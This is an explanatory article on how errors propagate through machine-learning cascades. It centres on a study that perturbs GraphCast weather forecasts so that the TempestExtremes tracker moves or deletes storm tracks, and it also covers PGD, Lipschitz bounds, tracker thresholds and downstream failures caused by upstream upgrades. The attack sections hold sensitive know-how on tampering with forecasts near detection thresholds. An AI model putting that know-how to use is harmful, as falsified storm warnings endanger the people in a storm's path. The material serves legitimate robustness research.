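# Error propagation in cascaded machine-learning pipelines: how changing an upstream model's output changes a downstream detector's decisions

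## Models in series, and the storm-tracking example

A cascade, or pipeline, is a system of two or more stages run in series, each taking the previous stage's output as its input. The stages may be machine-learning models, hand-written programs or both. An error in an early stage becomes part of the data that later stages use. It may grow, or it may disappear because a later stage is insensitive to it. Researchers study error propagation to learn which of these will happen and how large an early change has to be before it alters the final result.

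Cascades are common in applied machine learning. A car's software may contain one model that estimates the distance to each point in a camera image and another that detects pedestrians from those estimates. A weather service may run one model that predicts pressure, wind and temperature around the globe, then a program that searches the prediction for hurricanes. In both cases the last stage gives a decision (there is a pedestrian, the storm will be at this location on Thursday), and whoever acts on it rarely looks at the first model's output.

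A two-stage pipeline is enough to show the problem. Let X be the input, f the upstream model, and Y = f(X) its output, which is a forecast in the weather example. The downstream stage g turns Y into a decision Z = g(Y), so the whole system computes g(f(X)). A prime marks altered data, so Y′ is a changed forecast and Y′ − Y is the perturbation.

### Why the stages are separate

An engineer could in principle train f and g together, using errors in Z to correct both. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, explain why this is often infeasible in large systems, which may contain thousands of models. Different teams build the parts, and a cloud provider may own one that its customers cannot change. The parts may also need different update schedules. A company may retrain a personalisation model every few hours, which would be impractical for a large language model. One upstream model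 may feed hundreds of downstream ones, with no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each. Some parts, such as a storm tracker made of hand-written rules, are not differentiable, meaning that they give a training algorithm no slope to follow.

Separation works well in ordinary software because each module has a specification, so a programmer can replace one module without disturbing the others. Wu and colleagues point out that learned models lack an explicit specification. No document states which errors in Y are harmless to g. Designers tune g on some body of data, and g then applies the same procedure to any input.

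The developers of the tracker in the weather example chose its default settings so that its tracks from six-hourly analyses (best estimates of the actual state of the atmosphere) would closely match observed storms. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) used these settings for every forecast model it studied. This is sensible for a fair comparison, but none of the tracker's rules checks the forecast against an observation. The tracker therefore counts any low-pressure centre that meets its criteria as a storm, whether the centre came from sound physics, a model error or tampering.

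### From GraphCast to TempestExtremes

The running example comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method called Cyc-Attack. The upstream model f is GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. The downstream stage g is TempestExtremes, a rule-based program that looks for low-pressure centres with warm air aloft and joins them into tracks.

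GraphCast takes two states of the global atmosphere, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. To forecast further, it uses its own prediction as input and repeats the step (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). By the third step, both inputs are its own earlier outputs. The upstream stage is therefore already a kind of chain, and a disturbance in X must persist through many passes through the same network to reach the end of Y.

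Deng and colleagues ran this loop for 12 steps (three days) on a large set of storms and for 38 steps (nine and a half days) on ten major storms. They used a small version of GraphCast with a grid spacing of one degree, or about 111 kilometres at the equator. Each grid point has 83 forecast values: five surface quantities, plus six atmospheric quantities at each of 13 pressure levels. A single state on the 180 by 360 grid therefore contains about 5.4 million values, and a 38-step forecast contains roughly 200 million.

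TempestExtremes uses only five of the 83 values at each point in GraphCast's forecast, Y. These give it sea-level pressure, surface wind speed and the thickness of a layer of the upper atmosphere. It also uses ground elevation, which does not change. Its output, Z in the study's notation, is a stack of maps, one per time step, with a 1 where there is a tropical cyclone and a 0 everywhere else. Usually only one or two points on each map hold a 1.

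Meteorologists typically pair models this way to get storm tracks from learned weather models, so a reported track depends on the tracker g as well as the weather model f. DeepMind did not train GraphCast specifically to forecast cyclones, and Lam and colleagues obtained tracks by running a separate tracking algorithm on its forecasts. In *TCBench*, a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues (2026) use TempestExtremes to derive tracks from learned models whose tracks are not readily available. They also observe that the developers of the learned models Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet, GraphCast and GenCast chose different trackers, which complicates comparison.

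The upstream model is in operational use. The US weather agency NOAA introduced the AIGFS forecast system in December 2025. AIGFS is a fine-tuned version of GraphCast, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. It runs four times a day and forecasts up to 16 days ahead, according to NOAA's *NCEP/EMC AIGFS Operational Verification* page.

Newer designs shorten the cascade but do not fully remove it. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announcement describes a single model, trained on both global weather and historical storm records, that predicts a cyclone's track and strength itself. Like GraphCast, the model starts from two earlier weather states, but *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) lists storm position, wind and pressure among the predicted quantities. A program still has to turn part of the output into a track, because a referee in the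 accompanying *Peer Review File* (2026) describes that part as a map of the probability that a cyclone exists, and the code the referees examined includes a cyclone tracker.

### Gradients, perturbations and PGD

The gradient of a function lists, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Training a neural network means computing the gradient of a loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, with respect to the network's weights, and then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the data, and adjust the data.

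The result is an adversarial perturbation, a usually small change to the data that someone has chosen to produce a particular error. The effects of random noise across thousands of values mostly cancel out, but an adversarial perturbation moves each value in whichever direction helps produce the error.

"Small" needs a definition. The usual one is the infinity norm, which is the largest change at any single value. A perturbation budget δ (some papers write ε) then means that no value may move by more than δ from where it started. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches within that limit by repeating one update:

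Y′ ← Clip( Y′ − η · sign(∇L) )

Here L is a loss that falls as the decision approaches what the attacker wants, ∇L is its gradient with respect to Y′, and η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value with a nonzero slope moves up or down by exactly η. Clipping then keeps each value within δ of its original.

A toy downstream stage reads two values, computes a score s = 2y₁ − y₂, and reports a storm when s reaches 1.5. The original data are y₁ = 0.30 and y₂ = −0.50, which give a score of 1.10 and no storm. An attacker who wants it to report a storm can minimize the loss L = (1.5 − s)². The gradient at the starting point is −1.6 for y₁ and +0.8 for y₂, with signs −1 and +1. Subtracting these signs raises y₁ and lowers y₂. With a step of 0.08 and a budget of 0.10, two updates go as follows.

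| | y₁ | y₂ | Score | Storm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | −0.50 | 1.10 | no |
| After the first step | 0.38 | −0.58 | 1.34 | no |
| Second step, before clipping | 0.46 | −0.66 | 1.58 | yes |
| Second step, after clipping | 0.40 | −0.60 | 1.40 | no |

The attack fails because a budget of 0.10 can raise this score by at most 0.30, which is too little to make the toy stage report a storm. More steps would not help. With a budget of 0.15, the second step would end at 0.45 and −0.65, the score would be 1.55, and the same stage would report a storm. The budget limits the change to each value but does not directly limit the total change, so its effect depends heavily on how many values g combines. If a score were the sum of a thousand values, a budget of 0.10 could shift it by 100.

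PGD's standing as an attack comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry, Makelov and colleagues. They argued that gradient-based attacks are in some sense universal for current deep learning, since practitioners solve most machine-learning problems with gradient methods. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. In work on image classifiers, the update often has a plus sign because the attacker wants to increase the loss on the correct answer. Deng and colleagues use a minus sign because they are steering towards a chosen answer.

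Their settings also show that a stated budget may not limit the perturbations. They allow changes to the forecast of up to δ = 10, with a step size of 0.01 and at most 1,000 steps. Even a value that moved in the same direction at every step would change by no more than 10, so clipping never changes anything. If the perturbations stay small, something other than the budget must be limiting them.

### Two points of attack and three aims

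An attacker can disturb a two-stage cascade in two places. In a downstream attack, the attacker alters f's forecast before it reaches g, looking for a Y′ such that g(Y′) matches a chosen target decision Z*. In an upstream attack, the attacker alters the input to f, looking for an X′ such that g(f(X′)) matches Z*, so the change must pass through both stages.

This affects which data are worth altering. Changing humidity in Y has no effect on TempestExtremes, which never reads it, but changing humidity in X could matter a good deal because GraphCast uses all its input variables to predict the next pressure and wind fields. Unlike an upstream attacker, a downstream attacker can also choose a Y′ that GraphCast could never produce.

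The two attacks also require different access. A downstream attacker must be able to change forecast files, while an upstream attacker must be able to change the weather data that enter the model. As precedents, Deng and colleagues cite a 2014 intrusion into NOAA's systems that disrupted satellite data, and a French investigation into suspected tampering with temperature sensors at a Paris airport, where odd readings had coincided with profitable bets on the weather. Both cases concern observations, so they resemble the upstream attack more closely than the downstream one. Neither involved steering a storm track, and Deng and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to the data.

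An attacker may want to invent, remove or move an event such as a storm. In the maps in Z, inventing a storm means turning some 0s into 1s, and removing one means turning its 1s into 0s. Moving a storm requires both at once, so an attempt that only half succeeds can leave two storms on the map or none. Deng and colleagues mostly study moving storms. Their target tracks start where the original track starts and cover the same distance in each step, but bend in a new direction. In their opening illustration, the forecast path of Hurricane Maria shifts towards a region full of oil refineries. The imagined attacker profits from the market's reaction, while the US East Coast is left under-prepared. They also test removal alone, on Hurricane Zeta. For invention, they cite earlier work by Imgrund and colleagues, who perturbed regional observations to induce false forecasts of extreme events.

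### What the attacker can see

Security researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only run the model and see its output. A gray-box attack falls between these, with the attacker having partial knowledge of the model. Deng and colleagues treat f as a white box and g as a black box.

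The assumption about f is easy to defend because DeepMind has released three trained versions of GraphCast, and Google now offers code and weights for a family of weather models, including a deterministic graph-network model.

The rules of g, TempestExtremes, are public, so the term "black box" can mislead. Ullrich, Zarzycki and colleagues (2021), in *TempestExtremes v2.1*, describe it as open-source C++ software with no hard-coded thresholds, so a user can pass on the whole procedure by sharing the commands. Deng and colleagues print the thresholds they used. But the program lacks a useful gradient. A rule such as "the wind must reach 10 metres per second" gives the same answer at 7 as at 8, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the answer jumps and no slope exists. PGD has no direction to follow, however well the attacker knows the rules. Deng and colleagues therefore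 train a surrogate, a differentiable imitation of the tracker.

Someone attacking a real weather service would probably know less than this. NOAA's AIGFS is a fine-tuned version of GraphCast, so its weights differ from the public ones, and its grid is four times finer in each direction than the one in the experiments. Deng and colleagues state that they did not target any specific operational system.

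## How a change upstream becomes a different decision downstream

A weather model responds gradually to a change in its input, and it can be possible to calculate a limit on how far its forecast moves. That kind of limit doesn't work for a storm tracker, because the tracker either keeps its answer or changes it. The effect of an upstream error depends on how strongly each gradual stage magnifies it and, at the tracker, on how close the forecast already is to a threshold.

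### A limit on error growth in smooth stages

Suppose each stage of a cascade has an ideal version hₖ, which always gives the correct output, and an actual version ĥₖ, which approximates it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the final error from two numbers for each stage. The first, εₖ, is the largest possible difference between the outputs of the actual and ideal versions on the same input. The second, the Lipschitz constant Lₖ, is the largest factor by which the ideal version can magnify a difference between two inputs. If Lₖ is 3, inputs that differ by 0.1 give outputs that differ by at most 0.3.

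Let xₖ be the output of stage k in the ideal cascade, x̂ₖ the output in the actual one, and eₖ the distance between them. Adding and subtracting hₖ(x̂ₖ₋₁) splits the error into two parts:

x̂ₖ − xₖ = [ĥₖ(x̂ₖ₋₁) − hₖ(x̂ₖ₋₁)] + [hₖ(x̂ₖ₋₁) − hₖ(xₖ₋₁)]

The first bracket compares the two versions on the same input, so its size is at most εₖ. The second compares the ideal version's outputs for two inputs that lie eₖ₋₁ apart, so its size is at most Lₖeₖ₋₁. Therefore:

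eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖeₖ₋₁

Both cascades start from the same data, so e₀ = 0. Applying the inequality three times gives:

e₃ ≤ ε₃ + L₃ε₂ + L₃L₂ε₁

In longer cascades, too, the constants of all the later stages multiply each stage's own error, so an early error has the most opportunities to grow. The table shows what happens to one set of errors when later stages magnify differences and when they halve them.

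| Stage | Own error ε | L, magnifying | Limit on total error | L, shrinking | Limit on total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | – | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 + 2 × 0.50 = 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.175 |

In the magnifying cascade, stage 1 accounts for 0.60 of the final 1.05, although its own error is half of stage 2's. In the shrinking cascade, stage 1 accounts for 0.025 of 0.175. An engineer with time to improve one model would choose stage 1 in the magnifying cascade and stage 2 in the shrinking one.

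The same reasoning applies to tampering. The comparison is now between two runs of the actual system, one with altered data, so the stages' own errors drop out. If the alteration has size e₀, the final outputs differ by at most e₀ times the product of all the actual stages' constants.

When data passes through the same network repeatedly, the product of the per-step factors grows or shrinks quickly. If each of GraphCast's 38 forecast steps could magnify a difference by up to 1.2 times (an invented figure), the final difference could be up to about 1,000 times the initial one. With a limit of 0.9 per step, it would be less than 2% of the initial difference. According to Rocha and colleagues, this is why models with excellent one-step accuracy can still do badly on long forecasts, since an error of 0.0001 that nobody would notice after one step may be obvious after twenty.

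### Why most errors stay well below the limit

A difference reaches the limit only if every stage amplifies it by that stage's maximum, which rarely happens. For example, one stage might multiply its first value by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next might multiply the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each stage has L = 10, so the limit allows a difference to grow 100-fold, but the two stages together return every difference to its original size.

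Layers inside a neural network behave similarly. Each layer's weight matrix stretches changes in one direction most, and those changes usually come out in a different direction. The next layer may barely respond to changes in that output direction. For this reason, *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) calls multiplying the layers' maximum stretches "very pessimistic". In its experiments, networks became more robust when they were trained with a penalty on alignment between one layer's output direction and the direction the next layer stretches most.

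Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimated how much the correction could matter. They considered layers that each have one dominant direction, unrelated to those of neighbouring layers. Each activation layer (the simple nonlinear function between two weight matrices) then cuts the limit by a factor of about π, so ten of them would cut it more than 90,000-fold. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the directions in real networks are not independent from layer to layer, so the reduction in trained networks is probably smaller, or at least the calculation cannot show that it is this large.

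The constant also has to cover the worst possible input. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) computed local constants for AlexNet, an early image classifier, at 500 images. Each local constant applies only near its image, and the paper found that only small perturbations changed the output by as much as the constant allows.

A deliberate perturbation gets closer to the limit than random error because someone has chosen its direction. In the earlier example of a score that sums a thousand values, moving every value by 0.10 in the same direction shifts the score by 100. Moving each value up or down by 0.10 at random typically shifts it by about 3, because the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values (0.10 × √1000 ≈ 3.2). Both perturbations have the same infinity norm, but the random one produces only about 3% of the largest possible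 shift. With a million values, it would produce 0.1%.

An attacker who can compute the gradient through the whole cascade can use it to choose the direction in which to change the input. This gradient already accounts for how the stages line up, so the attacker doesn't need to know which direction any single stage amplifies most. The AlexNet study used a closely related idea, building adversarial images from the direction in which the network's output varies most.

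A model's ordinary errors fall somewhere between independent noise and a deliberate attack. Forecast errors at neighbouring grid points tend to have the same sign, so they cancel less than independent noise would, but they are not chosen to change a particular decision.

### Thresholds and margins

Suppose a stage outputs 1 when the wind is at least 10 metres per second and 0 otherwise. Winds of 10.001 and 9.999 differ by 0.002, but the outputs differ by 1, so the stage magnifies the difference 500 times. If the winds were a thousand times closer together but still on opposite sides of the threshold, the factor would be 500,000. The factor grows without limit as the winds get closer, so no finite L covers every such pair. When both winds are on the same side of the threshold, the factor is zero.

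The inequality always holds with ε = 1 and L = 0, because the error of a yes-or-no answer is at most 1. But these values allow every answer to be wrong, so the inequality would be useless for testing a system.

A better measure is the margin, the distance from the current value to the threshold. If the threshold is 10, a wind of 10.1 has a margin of 0.1, and an error smaller than that cannot change the decision. A larger error can change it only if it moves the wind towards the threshold, so an error that raises the wind to 14 has no effect on the decision.

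When a stage combines several values before applying its threshold, the margin must be converted into a budget for each value. The toy stage in the earlier PGD example had a score of 2y₁ − y₂ = 1.10 and a threshold of 1.5, so its margin was 0.40. Moving each value by up to δ changes that score by at most 3δ. An attack therefore needs δ of at least 0.40/3, or about 0.133, which is why a budget of 0.10 failed and one of 0.15 succeeded.

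A rule-based tracker such as TempestExtremes follows its rules exactly, so it adds no error of its own in the sense of ε, but this does little to prevent wrong results when its input is wrong. Rocha and colleagues make this point about encodings of a problem, writing that exact execution downstream cannot correct an encoding that is already wrong.

### How TempestExtremes finds candidate storms

TempestExtremes works in two steps. DetectNodes examines each moment of the forecast separately and lists candidate storm centres. StitchNodes then joins candidates from successive moments into tracks. Ullrich and colleagues note that both steps use hard thresholds. This section describes their settings for tropical cyclones, which are also the settings Deng and colleagues adopted. TempestExtremes measures distances in degrees along the Earth's surface.

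DetectNodes begins with every grid point whose sea-level pressure is no higher than that of its neighbours. This test only compares adjacent values, which can be nearly equal near the bottom of a broad low. A very small change in pressure can therefore move the candidate to the next grid point, 111 kilometres away on the one-degree grid used in the Cyc-Attack experiments.

The candidate must then pass a closed-contour test, which requires the pressure to rise by at least 200 pascals (Pa) within 5.5° of it in every direction. According to UC Davis' *TempestExtremes User Guide*, the program searches outwards through neighbouring grid points and rejects the candidate if any path reaches 5.5° without the required rise. A low that is deep on three sides but open on the fourth therefore fails. The path with the smallest pressure rise determines how close a candidate is to failing, so a change along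 one narrow path can remove it even if the rest of the storm is unchanged.

The software can measure this margin. A separate function reports the largest rise that would still satisfy the contour test around a given storm. Ullrich and colleagues compare this calculation to filling a basin until fluid spills past the permitted distance. Subtracting 200 Pa from the largest rise gives the storm's margin.

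The supplement to Deng and colleagues' paper gives the required rise as 200 hPa (hectopascals). This is almost certainly a misprint for 200 Pa (pascals), which is 100 times smaller. Ullrich and colleagues give the figure in pascals, and *TempestExtremes* (Ullrich and Zarzycki, 2017), the paper on the first version of the software, gives "200 Pa (2 hPa)" for the same kind of test. Sea-level pressure across the attack study's 285 storm cases ranges from 91,303 to 106,822 Pa, a spread of about 155 hPa, so the tracker could not have found any storms in that data if it had required a 200 hPa rise, and it found many.

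The third test looks for a warm core, which distinguishes tropical cyclones from the storms of higher latitudes. Warm air expands, so the layer between the 500 and 300 hPa pressure levels is thicker above a tropical cyclone than around it. DetectNodes finds the greatest thickness within 1° of the candidate and requires it to fall by 58.8 m²/s² in every direction within 6.5°. This threshold is in units of geopotential and corresponds to 6 metres of height, so converting the data to metres without changing the threshold from 58.8 would make the rule almost ten times stricter.

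DetectNodes also removes any candidate with a deeper minimum within 6°, so an upstream change that deepens one low can delete a nearby storm. Ullrich and Zarzycki describe this removal as happening before the contour tests, whereas Ullrich and colleagues describe it as the last step. If the removal comes first, a deep low with no warm core could eliminate a tropical cyclone and then fail the warm-core test itself, leaving neither as a candidate.

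For each surviving candidate, DetectNodes records the pressure and ground elevation at the centre and the highest wind speed within 2°. The next step applies its wind test to that highest speed, so raising one grid point above 10 m/s is enough for a candidate to pass, while failing requires every point within 2° to be below 10 m/s. Near the equator, a one-degree grid has 13 such points, counting the centre.

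That 2° radius is also a threshold. When Deng and colleagues reproduced the wind calculation in Python, some points almost exactly 2° from the center fell inside the circle in one program and outside it in the other because of rounding. They removed the mismatch by adding one hundred-millionth of a degree to the radius in both programs.

### How it joins candidates into a track

StitchNodes connects candidates over time and then discards any track that fails one of these rules:

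| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Distance between successive detections | at most 8° |
| Time between successive detections | at most 24 hours |
| Time from first to last detection | at least 54 hours |
| Wind speed | at least 10 m/s in at least 10 time steps |
| Latitude | no further north than 50°N in at least 10 steps, and no further south than 50°S in at least 10 |
| Ground elevation | at most 150 metres in at least 10 steps |

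The elevation rule removes false lows that appear over mountains, where a model has to estimate what the pressure would be at sea level.

Some of these rules are loose. A storm would have to travel at almost 150 km/h to move 8° in six hours, far faster than tropical cyclones normally do. With six-hourly data, the 24-hour gap allows three missed detections in a row, so losing the candidate at one step does not necessarily break a track, and a track can continue after a storm weakens briefly over land.

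The counts are stricter than the lifetime rule. In UC Davis' guide, a track's duration runs from its first point to its last, so 24 hours corresponds to five six-hourly steps and 54 hours to ten. Any track that passes the wind count has ten qualifying steps, so it has lasted at least 54 hours and also passes the lifetime rule. But a track can last 54 hours and still fail the count because it has gaps or weak winds. The ten qualifying steps need not be consecutive, and the steps that satisfy one rule need not be the ones that satisfy another.

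The number of steps at which a storm can miss the wind threshold and still be detected depends on the length of the forecast. In the Cyc-Attack study, a storm present throughout a 12-step forecast can miss it at no more than two steps, while one present throughout a 38-step forecast can miss it at up to 28. The stricter limit in the shorter forecasts may help explain why only 149 of the 285 three-day cases contained any track for Deng and colleagues to attack, because the forecasts start when a storm forms and its winds are often still weak. GraphCast may also have failed to develop some of the storms.

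Users choose the thresholds. E3SM's *Tropical Cyclones analysis with TempestExtremes* applies the same software to output from E3SM, a US climate model, and requires a pressure rise of 300 Pa within 4°, steps of at most 6° and tracks of at least six detections. A low with a rise of 250 Pa fails E3SM's pressure test but passes the 200 Pa test by 50 Pa, if the rise occurs close enough to the centre. The margin therefore depends on both the storm and the thresholds. Ullrich and Zarzycki warn that trackers can give "wildly varying results" depending on the thresholds, and recommend using an ensemble of settings rather than one.

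### Deleting a track by changing one value

In a three-day forecast of a hypothetical storm, DetectNodes finds a candidate at all 12 steps. Each candidate has a deep low and a clear warm core, and lies over open tropical ocean. The highest wind within 2° of the centre, in metres per second, is as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
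| Original | 8.9 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| One value lowered | 8.9 | 9.6 | **9.9** | 10.8 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 11.0 |

The original winds reach 10 m/s at exactly ten steps, from the third to the twelfth, so StitchNodes accepts the track. Suppose that at step 3 only one grid point within 2° has a wind above 10 m/s, and that this wind blows due east, so a single forecast value determines its speed. Lowering that value from 10.1 to 9.9 leaves nine qualifying steps. StitchNodes then discards the whole track, including the steps where the wind exceeds 15 m/s.

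One of the forecast's roughly 65 million values has changed by 0.2 m/s. A forecaster looking at the wind maps would see no difference, but twelve 1s in the tracker's output have become 0s, which removes the storm from the output. The reverse change would create a new track.

A much larger change to the same storm can have no effect. Lowering the peak wind at step 9 from 16.5 to 10.5 m/s is a change thirty times as large, and would matter a great deal to anyone in the storm's path. But the wind still qualifies at that step, so the count stays at ten and the tracker reports the same track.

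Adding 1,000 Pa to the sea-level pressure at every grid point would also leave the detected storm locations unchanged, even though it alters 64,800 values per step, each by five times the rise that the contour test requires. The tracker only compares pressures with one another, so every minimum stays in place and the pressure rise around it is the same. The reported central pressures would be 1,000 Pa too high.

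### When a cascade amplifies a change and when it absorbs it

The limit for smooth stages gives the largest error that could reach the thresholded stage. If that error is smaller than the margin there, it cannot change the decision. If each GraphCast step can again magnify a wind error by a factor of up to 1.2, ignoring the influence of other variables, an initial error of 0.05 m/s in the storm above could grow to 0.086 m/s by step 3, which is less than the margin of 0.1 m/s. The error also stays within the margin at every later step where the wind qualifies, so it cannot delete the track. An initial error of 0.06 m/s could reach 0.104 m/s by step 3 and delete the track.

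Wide margins late in a forecast give limited protection because earlier errors can grow by then. At step 12 the storm's margin is 1.0 m/s, ten times that at step 3, but an error could have grown almost ninefold, so an initial error of 0.12 m/s could exceed the margin.

A cascade amplifies a change when it lies along a direction that successive stages keep stretching, or when it alters a value close to a threshold. The effect is greatest when many results depend on one condition, as all twelve points of the track depended on the tenth qualifying wind. The cascade absorbs a change when the smooth stages shrink it, when the downstream stage never reads the altered values or compares only their differences, or when the values are far from the thresholds. Having more qualifying time steps than the detector requires also helps absorb a change. If the hypothetical storm had lasted one more step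 with a wind above 10, the altered value at step 3 would have made no difference.

Strong storms usually have wider margins than weak ones, and the tracker's detection rates are consistent with this. Ullrich and colleagues report that in ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather, the tracker found 78% of all observed tropical cyclones but 95% of those with winds above 33 m/s. Some of the difference may reflect how well ERA5 represents weak storms.

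A track must pass every rule, so an upstream change can delete a storm more easily than it can create one. Breaking any single rule at enough steps deletes the storm, so the change only has to break the easiest one. To create a storm in calm weather, the change has to produce a closed low with a warm core above it and winds of 10 m/s nearby, at ten different steps, with each position close enough to the last for StitchNodes to join them.

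## Errors that arise without an attacker

A cascade can make errors when nobody has tampered with it, because sensors degrade, weather changes, and teams replace their models. Even a more accurate upstream model can make the cascade's final decisions worse.

### Self-defeating improvements

Wu and colleagues named the problem of self-defeating improvements and gave it an early detailed analysis. Suppose a team replaces the upstream model f with f′, which scores better on f's own test, and then retrains every downstream model on the new outputs using the same training method. The change is a self-defeating improvement if at least one downstream model still does worse on its own test than it did with f. Because the downstream models are retrained, the definition excludes those that fail only because the new outputs are unfamiliar.

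To find the causes, Wu and colleagues split the downstream stage's average loss into parts. Let R(g∘f) be the loss of the actual system, and R* the lowest loss that any system could achieve from the raw input. Two more quantities lie between them. R_any(f) is the lowest loss that any downstream model could achieve from f's output, and R_family(f) is the lowest that the team's chosen type of downstream model could achieve. Then:

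R(g∘f) − R* = [R_any(f) − R*] + [R_family(f) − R_any(f)] + [R(g∘f) − R_family(f)]

The bracketed terms are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is exact, unlike the upper limit on error growth in the previous section. If an update cuts the upstream error from 0.10 to 0.06 but raises the approximation error from 0.02 to 0.08, and the estimation error stays the same, the system's loss rises by 0.02.

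Upstream error is the loss that remains even with the best possible downstream model, because the upstream model's output lacks the necessary information. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that learns to separate cats from dogs. An update might improve it by giving all dogs nearly the same internal representation. A downstream model that uses this representation to identify dog breeds would then have little information for telling them apart.

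Approximation error arises when the upstream output contains the necessary information but the downstream model is too simple to use it. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, the upstream model f predicts a point on a plane for each example, and the downstream model g separates two classes of points with a straight line. Updating f brings its points closer to the truth, but the true classes have a curved boundary, which a straight line can't match. The old points were less accurate but happened to be easier to separate with a line.

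Estimation error comes from limited training data. In a similar illustration, g can draw curved boundaries but has only six training examples. g can represent a good boundary for the improved points, but that boundary is more complicated than the old one, and six examples are too few to find it.

A downstream stage that combines the answers of two upstream models can also fail when one of them improves. If the two models make different mistakes, and an update makes one more accurate but identical to the other, the downstream stage loses the extra information that the old model supplied. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could happen with models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement and whether the user will buy the product, since a purchase can only follow a click.

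### Better depth estimates, worse car detection

Wu and colleagues also produced the effect in a system like one a self-driving car might use. The upstream model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each pixel's disparity, or how far a point shifts between the images. A fixed formula, depth = C/disparity, converts the estimates into a three-dimensional cloud of points. Separate downstream models find cars and pedestrians in the cloud.

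They trained two versions of the same disparity network, the old one to minimise depth error and the new one to minimise disparity error. The average disparity error on the upstream test fell from 1.28 with the old version to 1.21 with the new one. They then trained two types of detector on each version's output and scored them by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. The scores below are for three-dimensional boxes.

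| Objects detected | Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
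| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

Car detection got worse with both detectors, probably because of upstream error. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so the same small disparity error causes about four times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 20. Training on depth, unlike training on disparity, therefore puts most of the weight on distant points. The new model's disparity error was lower within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but higher beyond that (1.20 against about 1.1), and most cars in the data are relatively far away.

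It is fair to say that the new model in the car result was never really better and only scored better on a badly chosen test. But an upstream team has to choose some test, and with many downstream users, no single test will suit them all.

The pedestrian result has a different explanation. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate, so the detectors' input had probably improved. But the detectors also trained on distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had become noisier, and this seems to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the new disparity model gave better results with both detectors. Point-RCNN's score, however, recovered only to 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it achieved with the old disparity model and the full training set.

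The car scores fell by only about one point, and Wu and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated training runs, so chance may account for some of the drop. Upstream accuracy still matters a great deal. The last column of the table shows that perfect disparities would raise Point-RCNN's car score by 28 points, even though a small improvement in the disparities lowered it.

### How long an upstream error matters

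In a moving car, a camera may produce one bad image and then a good one a moment later. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, model how long the bad image continues to cause errors downstream. They distinguish primary errors, which a module makes by itself, from propagated errors, which an upstream error triggers. The rate of errors in a downstream module at time t is:

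λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α · exp(−β(t − tⱼ))

Here λ₀ is the constant rate of primary errors, and the sum covers every upstream error before time t, with tⱼ the time of each error. α is the immediate rise in the downstream error rate after an upstream error, so if α = 0, nothing propagates. β sets how quickly the effect fades, and a lower β means it lasts longer. If several modules feed the downstream one, each has its own α and β.

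For example, let α be 0.4 errors per second and β be 0.5 per second. An upstream error immediately raises the downstream rate by 0.4. The increase halves after 1.4 seconds and is down to 8% of its initial size after 5. Adding up the whole effect gives α/β, or 0.8 extra downstream errors on average. (In their numerical tests, Pan and colleagues multiply α by β in the formula, which makes α itself the expected number of extra errors.)

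Logs do not record which errors are propagated, so the method estimates the probability that a given error is primary as λ₀/λ(t). If λ₀ is 0.5 and a recent upstream error has added 0.4, the probability is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. Considering every earlier upstream error is slow, so Pan and colleagues divide the record into shorter windows and look for causes only within each one. Very short windows bias the estimates. In simulated data with a true α of 0.30 and a true λ₀ of 0.50, windows of 10 time units gave estimates of about 0.25 and 0.53. An investigator who examines only the moments just before each failure will likewise blame the last stage too often.

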